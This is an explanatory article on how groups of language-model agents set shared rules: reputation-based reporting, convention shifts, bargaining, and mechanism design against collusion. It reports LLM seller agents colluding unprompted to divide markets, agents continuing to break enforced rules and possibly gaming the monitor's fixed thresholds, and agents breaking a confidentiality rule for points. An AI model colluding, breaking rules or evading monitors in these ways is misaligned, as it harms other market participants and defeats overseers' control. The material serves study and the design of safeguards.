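| How the method handles a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
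|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the accused agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Has a small language model check the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also removes the reporter if the check fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weights reports by the reporter's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Does the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing reporters after a failed check deterred false reports, but it also punished honest mistakes by the reporter and errors by the checking model. In the chatbot environment, it did worse than chance. The last two methods avoid this by giving each agent a reputation based on its past reports:

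$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+f},$$

where $v$ is the number of its reports that passed the check and $f$ is the number that failed. A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the software checks the accused once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a poor record needs support from others.

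However, an agent can protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, it still has a reputation of 12/23, or about 0.52. The last method makes each false report more costly than the one before:

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+k(1+2+\dots+f)}.$$

With $k = 3$, the same agent's reputation drops to about 0.07, and it would take about ten reports from agents like it to trigger a check. If an agent keeps mixing true and false reports, its reputation continues to fall instead of levelling off.

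The researchers' best method came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations of environment and type of misaligned agent they tested. It removed half as many rule-following agents as the simplest method while catching the same share of violators, and it usually needed less computation than checking every report. Removing false reporters worked better where agents had explicit instructions to misuse reports, because those agents lied so often that this method quickly caught them.

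A reputation helps only if an agent cannot shed it. The simulated groups had fixed members, so an expelled agent could not return under a new name with a fresh record, as it might in an open network. The simulations also did not include attackers that try to deceive the model checking the reports. Agents can report only what they observe, so they can report a misleading advertisement but not a copy of a drawing that another agent secretly kept.

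### How large a minority can change a convention

Agents can also arrive at a shared rule without voting or being told to agree as a group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this with a simple naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). Their software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from the same list. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent had a record of only its last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

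Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single letter, within about fifteen rounds for three of the four models. The researchers then added committed agents that always chose a different letter, and measured how many it took to change the whole group's convention. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. Among the models, it ranged from 2% for Llama 3, the equivalent of one agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. Groups using Llama 3.1 abandoned one convention without any committed agents.

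The threshold depended partly on which letter the group had already adopted. In tests with two letters, each model's agents tended to converge on one of them, and it took more committed agents to overturn that letter than the other. Single agents with no memory of earlier encounters showed no clear preference. The preference developed because agents responded differently to the same pattern of encounters depending on which letters were involved. After two failed encounters, for example, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 85% of the time, but it chose Q only 45% of the time when the letters in that history were swapped.

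Tests on individual agents would therefore miss a tendency that appears only in groups. If agents developed conventions about logging in the same way, a small colluding group might be able to change the convention in some populations but not in others. A population might even drift to a looser one without an attacker.

The experiment does not show that this would happen with rules that protect anyone. The letters were interchangeable, and an agent gained nothing by holding out for a particular one. A principal that cares about logging can set a minimum for its agent, and an agent that keeps to it would refuse to follow a majority that wanted less. Each group also consisted of copies of a single model, whereas agents from different organisations may run on different models.

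Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, raise a more basic objection to this line of research. Agents may behave alike because they share an expectation about what is right, because they are imitating one another, or because they are pursuing their own advantage. Groups that behave alike for different reasons could react differently to disruption.

In one experiment, twelve agents played a game in which each decided how many of its ten tokens to give to a common fund. After each round, each agent privately reported what it thought others usually gave and what an agent ought to give. These questions changed the behaviour they were meant to measure, because the agents saw their own answers in the next round and gave 0.6 to 1.4 more tokens, depending on the model.

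The researchers also replaced four of the twelve agents with new ones that thought half the usual contribution was appropriate. This share exceeds the 25% threshold for people, yet the gap between the two groups shrank within five rounds and almost closed when the original group had played 20 rounds first. The result is consistent with that of Ashery and colleagues, because the newcomers could adjust to the others, while the committed agents in the naming game never changed their choice. Aiello, Baronchelli and others published a further study in 2026, on the effects of group size.

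### Bargaining compared with a known best outcome

To measure how much interference costs the parties, a researcher needs to know what they could have achieved without it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, a study published in August, used a bargaining task with a known best outcome. Two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. The first values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, while the second has the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their combined value is

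$$2 \times 100 + 2 \times 100 = 400.$$

Splitting both goods equally looks fair but gives only 300, or 75% of the best outcome.

The researchers designed message formats for A2A and for tools connected through MCP, but their paper's sample program calls the language models directly, so the results do not come from a live A2A system. They compared free conversation, a fixed format for offers, and the same format with software that checks each message against the rules. Two Llama models each completed 30 negotiations under each condition. The table shows the average share of the best outcome, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

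| Model | Free conversation | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

With a fixed format, every negotiation ended in agreement. Free conversation nearly always did too, and its scores are slightly too low because the software missed some agreements. The researchers read the smaller model's three apparent failures and found that two were deals. Checking the messages made results more consistent but barely improved the average. The checks also cannot detect a misleading argument in a correctly formatted message, so they would not stop the kind of persuasion that Wibowo and Polyzos warn about.

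A second test used a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This rule is strategyproof, so no bidder gains by misstating what the item is worth to it. The right bidder won in all 30 auctions with each model. The winning Llama 4 Scout agent bid its exact value every time, but the winning Llama 3.1 agent did so only once. A principal that checked only who won would not have noticed the difference. Voting rules that resist manipulation likewise remove the reason to misreport, but a language model may misreport anyway. A third task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs, produced agreement in only 1 of 24 attempts, partly because of faults in the test's design.

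The bargaining results also complicate the formal definition of a downgrade, which assumes that the parties' configurations determine what they would choose without an attacker. Two language-model agents with the same instructions may reach a different agreement each time, and in this task they usually fell well short of the best agreement even without interference. A single poor agreement is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Researchers would have to run many negotiations with and without interference and compare the results.

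None of these experiments measured whether an on-path attacker or a dishonest participant could make agents with different principals agree to weaker rules of conduct than they would have without interference, such as less logging, looser data limits or fewer human approvals. Their agents bargained over goods, tokens and letters, passed laws for a shared lake, or enforced rules that the researchers had chosen.

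## Mechanism design: setting a common level when participants may collude

The agents in Rehm's fishery voted for or against each law, but some shared rules require a group to choose a level. Suppose five firms run agents in the same marketplace for machined parts and need one rule on how much every agent must log, from 0 (no logging) to 10 (a full record of every message). Each firm reports the level it wants, and software turns the five reports into one level that binds them all. Economists call the study of such procedures mechanism design.

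The firms' ideal levels are 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9. If the software averaged honest reports, the rule would be 7.6. But the firm that wants 6 could bring the average down to 6.4, much closer to what it wants, by reporting 0. The firm that wants 9 would have a similar reason to exaggerate and report 10.

The software could instead take the lowest report, which is 6, or the median, which is 8. Both rules are strategyproof. For example, the firm that wants 6 gains nothing by reporting 0 under either rule. Under the minimum, it already has its ideal level, and reporting 0 would lower the common level to 0. Under the median, the reports would become 0, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and the common level would still be 8.

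### Moulin's theorem

These rules are strategyproof only if the firms' preferences are single-peaked. This means that each firm has one ideal level and likes the rule less the further it moves from that level in either direction. In the definition that Weymark (2011) gives in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, a participant with ideal level $p$ prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever

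$$y < x < p \quad \text{or} \quad p < x < y.$$

The definition doesn't determine how a firm ranks levels on opposite sides of its ideal. A firm whose ideal level is 6 may prefer 5 to 9, or the reverse.

In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin identified all the strategyproof rules for such preferences that treat participants alike and never choose a level that everyone would agree to change. As Weymark restates the theorem, each of these rules takes the median of the $n$ reports and $n-1$ fixed ballots:

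$$f = \text{median}(p_1, \dots, p_n, \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{n-1}).$$

The designer chooses the fixed ballots $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{n-1}$ before anyone reports. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), a survey, describes them as the votes of "phantom voters". Moulin considered only rules that depend on the participants' ideal levels, but later work showed that this restriction was unnecessary.

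With five firms there are four fixed ballots, so the software picks the fifth smallest of nine numbers. Placing all the fixed ballots at the ends of the scale gives five different rules:

| Fixed ballots | Level chosen | Firms bound to more than their ideal | Reports of 0 needed to bring the level to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 0 (the minimum) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Three at 0, one at 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
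| Two at 0, two at 10 (the median) | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| One at 0, three at 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Four at 10 (the maximum) | 9 | 4 | 5 |

When Agent Trust Negotiation takes the stricter of two settings, it applies the maximum rule. The maximum is the hardest rule to weaken, but it lets any single firm push everyone to level 10. A democratic argument for the median is that it selects the level that would beat every other level in a head-to-head majority vote, as *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) notes.

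Each rule also serves as Nego in the formal definition of a downgrade. Applied to the firms' true ideal levels, it gives the result they should reach without interference. Under the minimum, an on-path attacker who can change one report to 0 can lower the level from 6 to 0. Under the median, the most damaging single change is to the report of a firm that wants 8 or 9, which lowers the level from 8 to 7. Changing two reports can lower it to 6, and changing three lowers it to 0. The median stays within the range of the honest reports until the attacker controls a majority of the reports. This threshold is fixed, unlike the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention in the naming game, which varied from model to model.

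Signed reports would stop the outsider but not a firm that wants level 0. Such a firm reports 0 honestly, and strategyproofness does not protect against honest reports.

The designer can limit the damage by placing fixed ballots inside the scale. With two at 5 and two at 10, the five firms still get level 8 if they report honestly. If three or four of them report 0, the level falls only to 5. It goes below 5 only if all five firms ask for less than 5. The rule is still strategyproof by Moulin's theorem. However, somebody has to choose this floor of 5, and firms that want a weak rule have good reason to fight over that choice.

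### Rules that an agent can see through

A rule can be strategyproof without every agent recognising that honesty is best, as the Llama 3.1 bidders in Albayaydh and Zhao's auctions showed.

*Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) applies a stricter standard. A procedure is obviously strategyproof if, whenever a participant has to choose, the worst result it could get from an honest choice is at least as good as the best it could get from a dishonest one. The minimum can meet this standard if the software starts at level 0 and raises the level one step at a time until a firm stops it. A firm that wants 6 gets 4 if it stops the software at 4. If it waits for 6, it gets a level from 4 to 6, none of which is worse for it than 4.

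The median fails the standard with three or more participants. A firm that honestly reports 8 could end up with level 0 if enough others report 0, while a false report could lead to level 8 if the others report favourably. To see that lying never helps, the firm has to compare its two reports for every combination of the others' reports. An agent that reasons poorly may therefore handle the minimum better, although a hostile participant can ruin the minimum more easily.

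### What several participants can do together

A rule is group strategyproof if no group can make all its members better off by lying together. Every rule in Moulin's family has this property. In the median example, the firms at 6 and 7 want a level below 8, but both already report less than 8, so lowering their reports changes nothing. To lower the median, they need a firm that wants 8 or more to report less than 8, and that firm would lose by doing so. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) gives general conditions under which a rule that resists one liar also resists groups.

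Hellwig (2021), in *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences*, points out that this standard ignores the difficulty of forming and coordinating a group. This is cautious, since real colluders may fail to organise. The standard is less cautious about money, because it accounts only for whether each member prefers the new level, not for whether some members could pay others.

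Suppose each firm loses 1 for every step between the rule and its ideal level. The firms at 6 and 7 pay one of the firms at 8 to report 7. The reports are now 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9, so the median falls to 7. The firms at 6 and 7 each gain 1, and the firm that changed its report loses 1. If the firms at 6 and 7 each pay it 0.75, all three are better off, and the other two firms each lose 1.

The minimum is safe from this bribe because it already equals the lowest ideal level in the group, so no participant wants to pay for a weaker rule. The other four firms could pay the first one to report 7 and make the rule stricter. Outsiders could still bribe participants to weaken the rule, such as a data broker that would profit if the marketplace kept fewer records.

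Participants can also get extra votes by creating false identities. Suppose the level is the median of all reports. If a firm reports 0 and adds four false participants that do the same, it controls five of nine reports and brings the level to 0. If the level is the minimum, false participants give the firm no extra power, because its own report of 0 is already enough.

Groups can also gain from colluding without money or false identities when participants set several rules at once. Suppose three firms set the levels of logging and human approval by taking a separate median for each.

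| Firm | Ideal level of logging | Ideal level of human approval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 0 |
| Third | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |

The first firm cares twice as much about logging as about approval, and the second cares twice as much about approval as about logging. They agree to report 0 on both rules, so both medians fall to 0. If each step away from a firm's preferred level adds one point of loss, or two on the rule it cares about more, each colluding firm's loss drops from 10 to 5. The third firm gets none of the protection it wanted. Neither colluding firm could have gained by lying alone. Since agents usually negotiate logging, data limits and approvals together, such vote trading may be a more realistic danger than collusion over a single level.

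Preferences may also fail to be single-peaked. A firm might have to buy an expensive system before it can log anything. Once it has the system, full logging costs little more than partial logging and is worth more to its customers. The firm would then prefer level 10 to level 0, and level 0 to level 5. If the other firms report 0, 0, 5 and 9, an honest report of 10 makes the median 5. If the firm reports 0 instead, the median is 0, which it prefers. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) studies how much participants need to know about the others' votes to manipulate rules like these safely when preferences can take any form.

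### Participants who can leave

Under the median rule, the firms at 6 and 7 must log at level 8, and they may prefer to leave the marketplace. If both leave and log nothing, the other three still choose level 8, but the average across all five firms is 4.8. Under the minimum rule, all five could have logged at level 6. A stricter rule can therefore produce less logging overall if it drives participants away.

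Whether they leave depends on what they would lose. If the marketplace brings in most of their orders, they will probably accept level 8. If they can easily sell elsewhere, a majority has little power over them, and using the minimum has the advantage that no participant has to do more than it asked for.

Governments negotiating over climate change face this problem because countries can refuse to sign an agreement or withdraw from it. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed that they negotiate one minimum price on carbon emissions for all countries instead of a separate target for each. Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft also argued for a common price, and in an article with David MacKay they described the idea as "I will if you will". If the lowest proposed price binds everyone, a country can propose a high price without risking having to pay more than the others. The country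 with the lowest proposal also has a reason to raise it, because doing so raises every other country's price too.

*Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) tested this argument in 2018 with 500 people in a Munich laboratory. The participants played in groups of four, and the instructions never mentioned the climate. Each participant had between 80 and 200 points and could invest some of them in a common project. Each point invested returned 0.4 points to each of two members, 0.6 to the third and 0.8 to the fourth, whoever invested it. The group therefore received 2.2 points for each point invested, but the investor always got back less than one.

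Before investing, members could join a three-minute negotiation, which took one of three forms. In some groups, each member pledged its own investment. In others, the members had to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each member. In the remaining groups, each member proposed a minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal bound all who had joined the negotiation.

When members pledge individually, a member with a return of 0.4 loses 0.6 points by raising its pledge by one. Under a common minimum, if the member that made the lowest of four proposals raises it by one, all four invest another point, and that member gets back 1.6 points for the one it spends. It would get back 1.2 points with three negotiators and only 0.8 with two. Game theory therefore predicted that selfish players would pledge nothing individually but would reach the best possible result under a common minimum, provided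 at least three of them joined.

Real players were less selfish than this, but the ranking was the same. The table gives each amount as a share of the best possible investment, averaged over all participants, including those who stayed out of the negotiation.

| | Individual pledges | Separate amounts, agreed unanimously | One minimum for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, with enforcement | 40% | 33% | 73% |
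| Invested, with enforcement | 45% | 48% | 83% |
| Promised, without enforcement | 65% | 25% | 78% |
| Invested, without enforcement | 34% | 34% | 52% |

With enforcement, 82% of members joined the negotiation over a common minimum, almost the same share as for individual pledges, even though they could have stayed out and profited from the others' investments. The unanimous lists did badly mainly because only 43% of the negotiations over them ended in agreement. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four members identical costs and benefits, an equal split became the obvious choice, and the lists did about as well as the common minimum (58% and 57%).

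Without enforcement, people under the common minimum promised 78% but invested only 52%. Enforcement helped most under the common minimum, where it raised investment by 31 percentage points, compared with 11 for individual pledges and 14 for the lists.

Every member in this experiment gained when the group invested more, at least up to a high total, so the lowest proposal came from somebody who also wanted the project to succeed. A supplier that earns money by reusing its customers' drawings would have different interests, and it could set the minimum for everyone.

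In 1980, in work on fishing negotiations, the political scientist Arild Underdal called this danger the "law of the least ambitious programme". When an agreement needs the consent of every important party, it can go no further than the least enthusiastic one will accept. Schmidt and Ockenfels concede that, among 192 countries, some will always oppose an ambitious climate policy, and that including them under this rule would prevent any cooperation. They suggest starting with a "climate club", an idea of the economist William Nordhaus, in which a few large economies agree on a price and later draw in others with trade penalties and financial help.

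The firms in the marketplace could do the same. If the firm that wants 6 stayed out at first, the other four would have a minimum of 7. Underdal's argument and the Munich results are compatible because the minimum works well when members want a strict rule but fear others will take advantage of them, and it fails when even one member wants no rule. A group that uses the minimum therefore has to control who may join.

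### Collusion when participants report what a rule is worth

Neither the minimum nor the median accounts for how much each participant cares. A narrow majority with little at stake can impose a rule that badly hurts the others. The pivotal mechanism, which the economist Edward Clarke described in 1971, accounts for these differences by having participants report how much money a change is worth to them. The change passes if the reported values add up to more than zero. A participant whose report alters the decision pays a charge equal to the net loss this causes the others, according to their reports.

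Suppose three firms are deciding whether to adopt a weaker logging rule. It would cost firm A 30 and be worth 10 each to B and C. If everyone reports honestly, the total is

$$-30 + 10 + 10 = -10,$$

and the firms keep the stricter rule. Without A's report, the total would have been 20 and the weaker rule would have passed, so A pays 20. That is less than the 30 it would have lost.

No firm can gain by lying on its own. If B reports 40 instead of 10, the total becomes 20 and the weaker rule passes. But without B the total would have been −20, so B pays 20 for a change worth only 10 to it.

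If B and C both report 40, however, the total becomes 50. Without B's report it would still be 10, so the rule would pass anyway and B pays nothing. The same is true of C. Each false report makes the other appear not to have affected the decision.

| B reports | C reports | Weaker rule passes? | B's payment | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | Yes | 20 | −10 |
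| 25 | 25 | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| 40 | 40 | Yes | 0 | 10 |

B and C gain 20 between them and A loses 30, so the three firms together are worse off. The colluders need no secret payments and don't have to report the same number, as long as each reports more than 30. They do need some trust, because C has to pay 20 if B switches back to its true value of 10 at the last moment. But B has no reason to switch, since it gains 10 and pays nothing either way.

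A single firm can also carry out this attack under two names. If C did not exist, B could register twice and report 40 each time. It would get the weaker rule without paying, although it gains only 10 and A loses 30. All the messages would be genuine, and the transcript would show two participants with strong views.

### Three remedies and what they assume

Colluders may not trust one another, and a designer can exploit this. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed the idea in papers from 1997 and 2000. In their model, each participant knows what the decision is worth to itself but not to the others. To collude, the participants need a secret side contract that gives each a reason to join and to reveal its true value. The designer can therefore set payments in the official mechanism so that no workable side contract is profitable.

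Protection against collusion need not reduce efficiency when the participants' values are unrelated. When the values are related, a designer who faces no collusion can use one participant's report to check another's. Colluders can coordinate their reports to defeat that check, so the designer must accept a less efficient result. In Laffont and Martimort's 2000 paper on a public good, this loss arises because the mechanism that is best without collusion is vulnerable to it.

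The assumption of private values may hold less well for agents than for people, because two agents that could show each other their instructions would have little left to hide. In the pivotal example, B and C needed to know little about each other's values beyond the fact that both wanted the weaker rule.

Yeon-Koo Che and Jinwoo Kim showed in 2006 that, in a broad class of cases, a designer can prevent collusion without any loss and without knowing how the colluders bargain. Their approach makes the colluders as a group bear the consequences of their joint reports. In the logging example, a designer who knew that B and C were colluding could treat them as one participant. Their joint report would change the decision, so they would have to pay the 30 that A loses. They would gain only 20 from the weaker rule, so lying would not be worthwhile. Che and Kim's payments have a similar effect,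 but the designer doesn't need to identify a particular conspiracy.

Their result assumes that participants care only about expected gains and losses, not about risk, and that the designer knows how likely different values are. If some participants stay out of the conspiracy, the mechanism has to protect their incentives separately. The number of participants matters as well. In *Collusion-Proof Mechanism Design in Two-Agent Nonlinear Pricing Environments*, Meng and Tian (2014) found that with only two participants whose values are related, preventing collusion in the pricing problem they studied always leaves the designer worse off.

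Participants may also coordinate on whether to take part. *Auction design in the presence of collusion* studies bidders who do this and finds that the seller can earn as much as without collusion in some settings but not all. In the marketplace, B and C could threaten to leave together unless the others accept the weaker rule, and no formula for combining reports can stop them from making that threat.

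Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, set a much stricter standard, under which no group should be able to raise its members' combined gain by colluding, even if they can pay one another. For participants whose private information is a single number, such as the value of one item, they found that essentially only one kind of mechanism qualifies, in which the designer offers each participant a take-it-or-leave-it price fixed in advance. Lying together is then useless, because no report can change anyone's price. *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* similarly finds that a buyer has to offer a fixed price per unit when suppliers can exchange both money and goods among themselves.

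Suppose the marketplace could exempt firms from strict logging one at a time, and each exemption caused A a loss of 15. If it offered exemptions to B and C for 15 each, both would decline, even if they colluded, because an exemption is worth only 10 to either of them. But the marketplace has to know the harm to A before it sets the price. At a price of 5, both would buy, and A would lose 30.

A level that binds everyone cannot be sold to one firm at a time. The nearest equivalent to such a sale is to announce a level in advance and let each firm accept or decline it, which amounts to a floor. Colluders cannot bargain the level down by misreporting what they want, but it may be wrong for the group because it does not depend on the firms' reports. Goldberg and Hartline also designed mechanisms that resist collusion with high probability rather than certainty. These let an auctioneer use information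 from the bids and come close to the highest possible profit.

### Language-model sellers under enforced rules

These remedies rely on participants responding accurately to gains and losses, which language-model agents don't always do. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues to test whether penalties restrain such agents when they start to collude without being told to.

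Two agents each ran a firm and repeatedly decided how much to produce of two goods. The more they produced of a good in total, the lower its price:

$$P = \alpha - \frac{Q}{\beta},$$

where $Q$ is the total quantity and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe demand. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw up to 30 rounds of past prices, quantities, market shares and profits. They also kept notes on their plans. In such a market, the firms can collude by dividing the goods between them, so that each good has a single dominant seller who faces little competition.

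The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agents tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion and market division. In the third, software monitored the market and penalised signs of collusion under published rules.

The monitoring software used fixed statistical tests and no language model. It checked for firms that specialised in one good, goods with one dominant seller, and suspiciously similar changes in production. A first violation led to a warning. Further violations brought fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and finally suspension from the market for a period such as five rounds. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by competing again. The software never changed an agent's production decision.

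The fines follow a simple condition for deterrence:

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, $S$ is the expected loss from that penalty, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra 100 and leads to a penalty half the time, the penalty has to cost it at least 200. An agent that meets this condition has no reason to collude, even if it has no respect for the rule.

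Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition and 270 in all. They graded each run from 0 to 4 by how much more specialised and concentrated the market was than economic theory predicts for competing firms.

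| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The enforced rules lowered the average grade in all six pairings, while the written ban had no consistent effect. Under the ban, Grok-4 Fast playing against itself improved from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini playing against itself got worse, from 2.93 to 3.60. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion either, so a marketplace cannot rely on a variety of agents to prevent it.

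Agents under the enforced rules still broke them often. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs. The penalties therefore reduced collusion after it appeared more than they prevented it from starting. In the runs with penalties, the first took effect around the fifth round on average.

The improvement may be smaller than it appears. The researchers graded the runs on specialisation and concentration, the same two features the software penalised. Agents could have learned to stay below the thresholds while cooperating in some other way, and the researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. The agents under enforcement also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, so they had more information than agents given only the written ban. The researchers chose the fines and credits using preliminary runs.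 A market with two firms and fully public quantities is also unusually easy to monitor.

Written instructions can work in other conditions. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested agents that had to pass on a confidential file and could score higher by breaking a rule about who might receive it. A detailed written rule led to no violations in 384 runs, while a brief version led to 27 and no rule to 46. The detailed rule explained that summarising or relabelling a file did not lift the restriction. The task also offered a permitted route, through approval, that earned 9 points compared with 10 for the forbidden one, so an agent gave up little by obeying. Each agent decided alone, without a competitor whose cooperation could increase the gain from breaking the rule.
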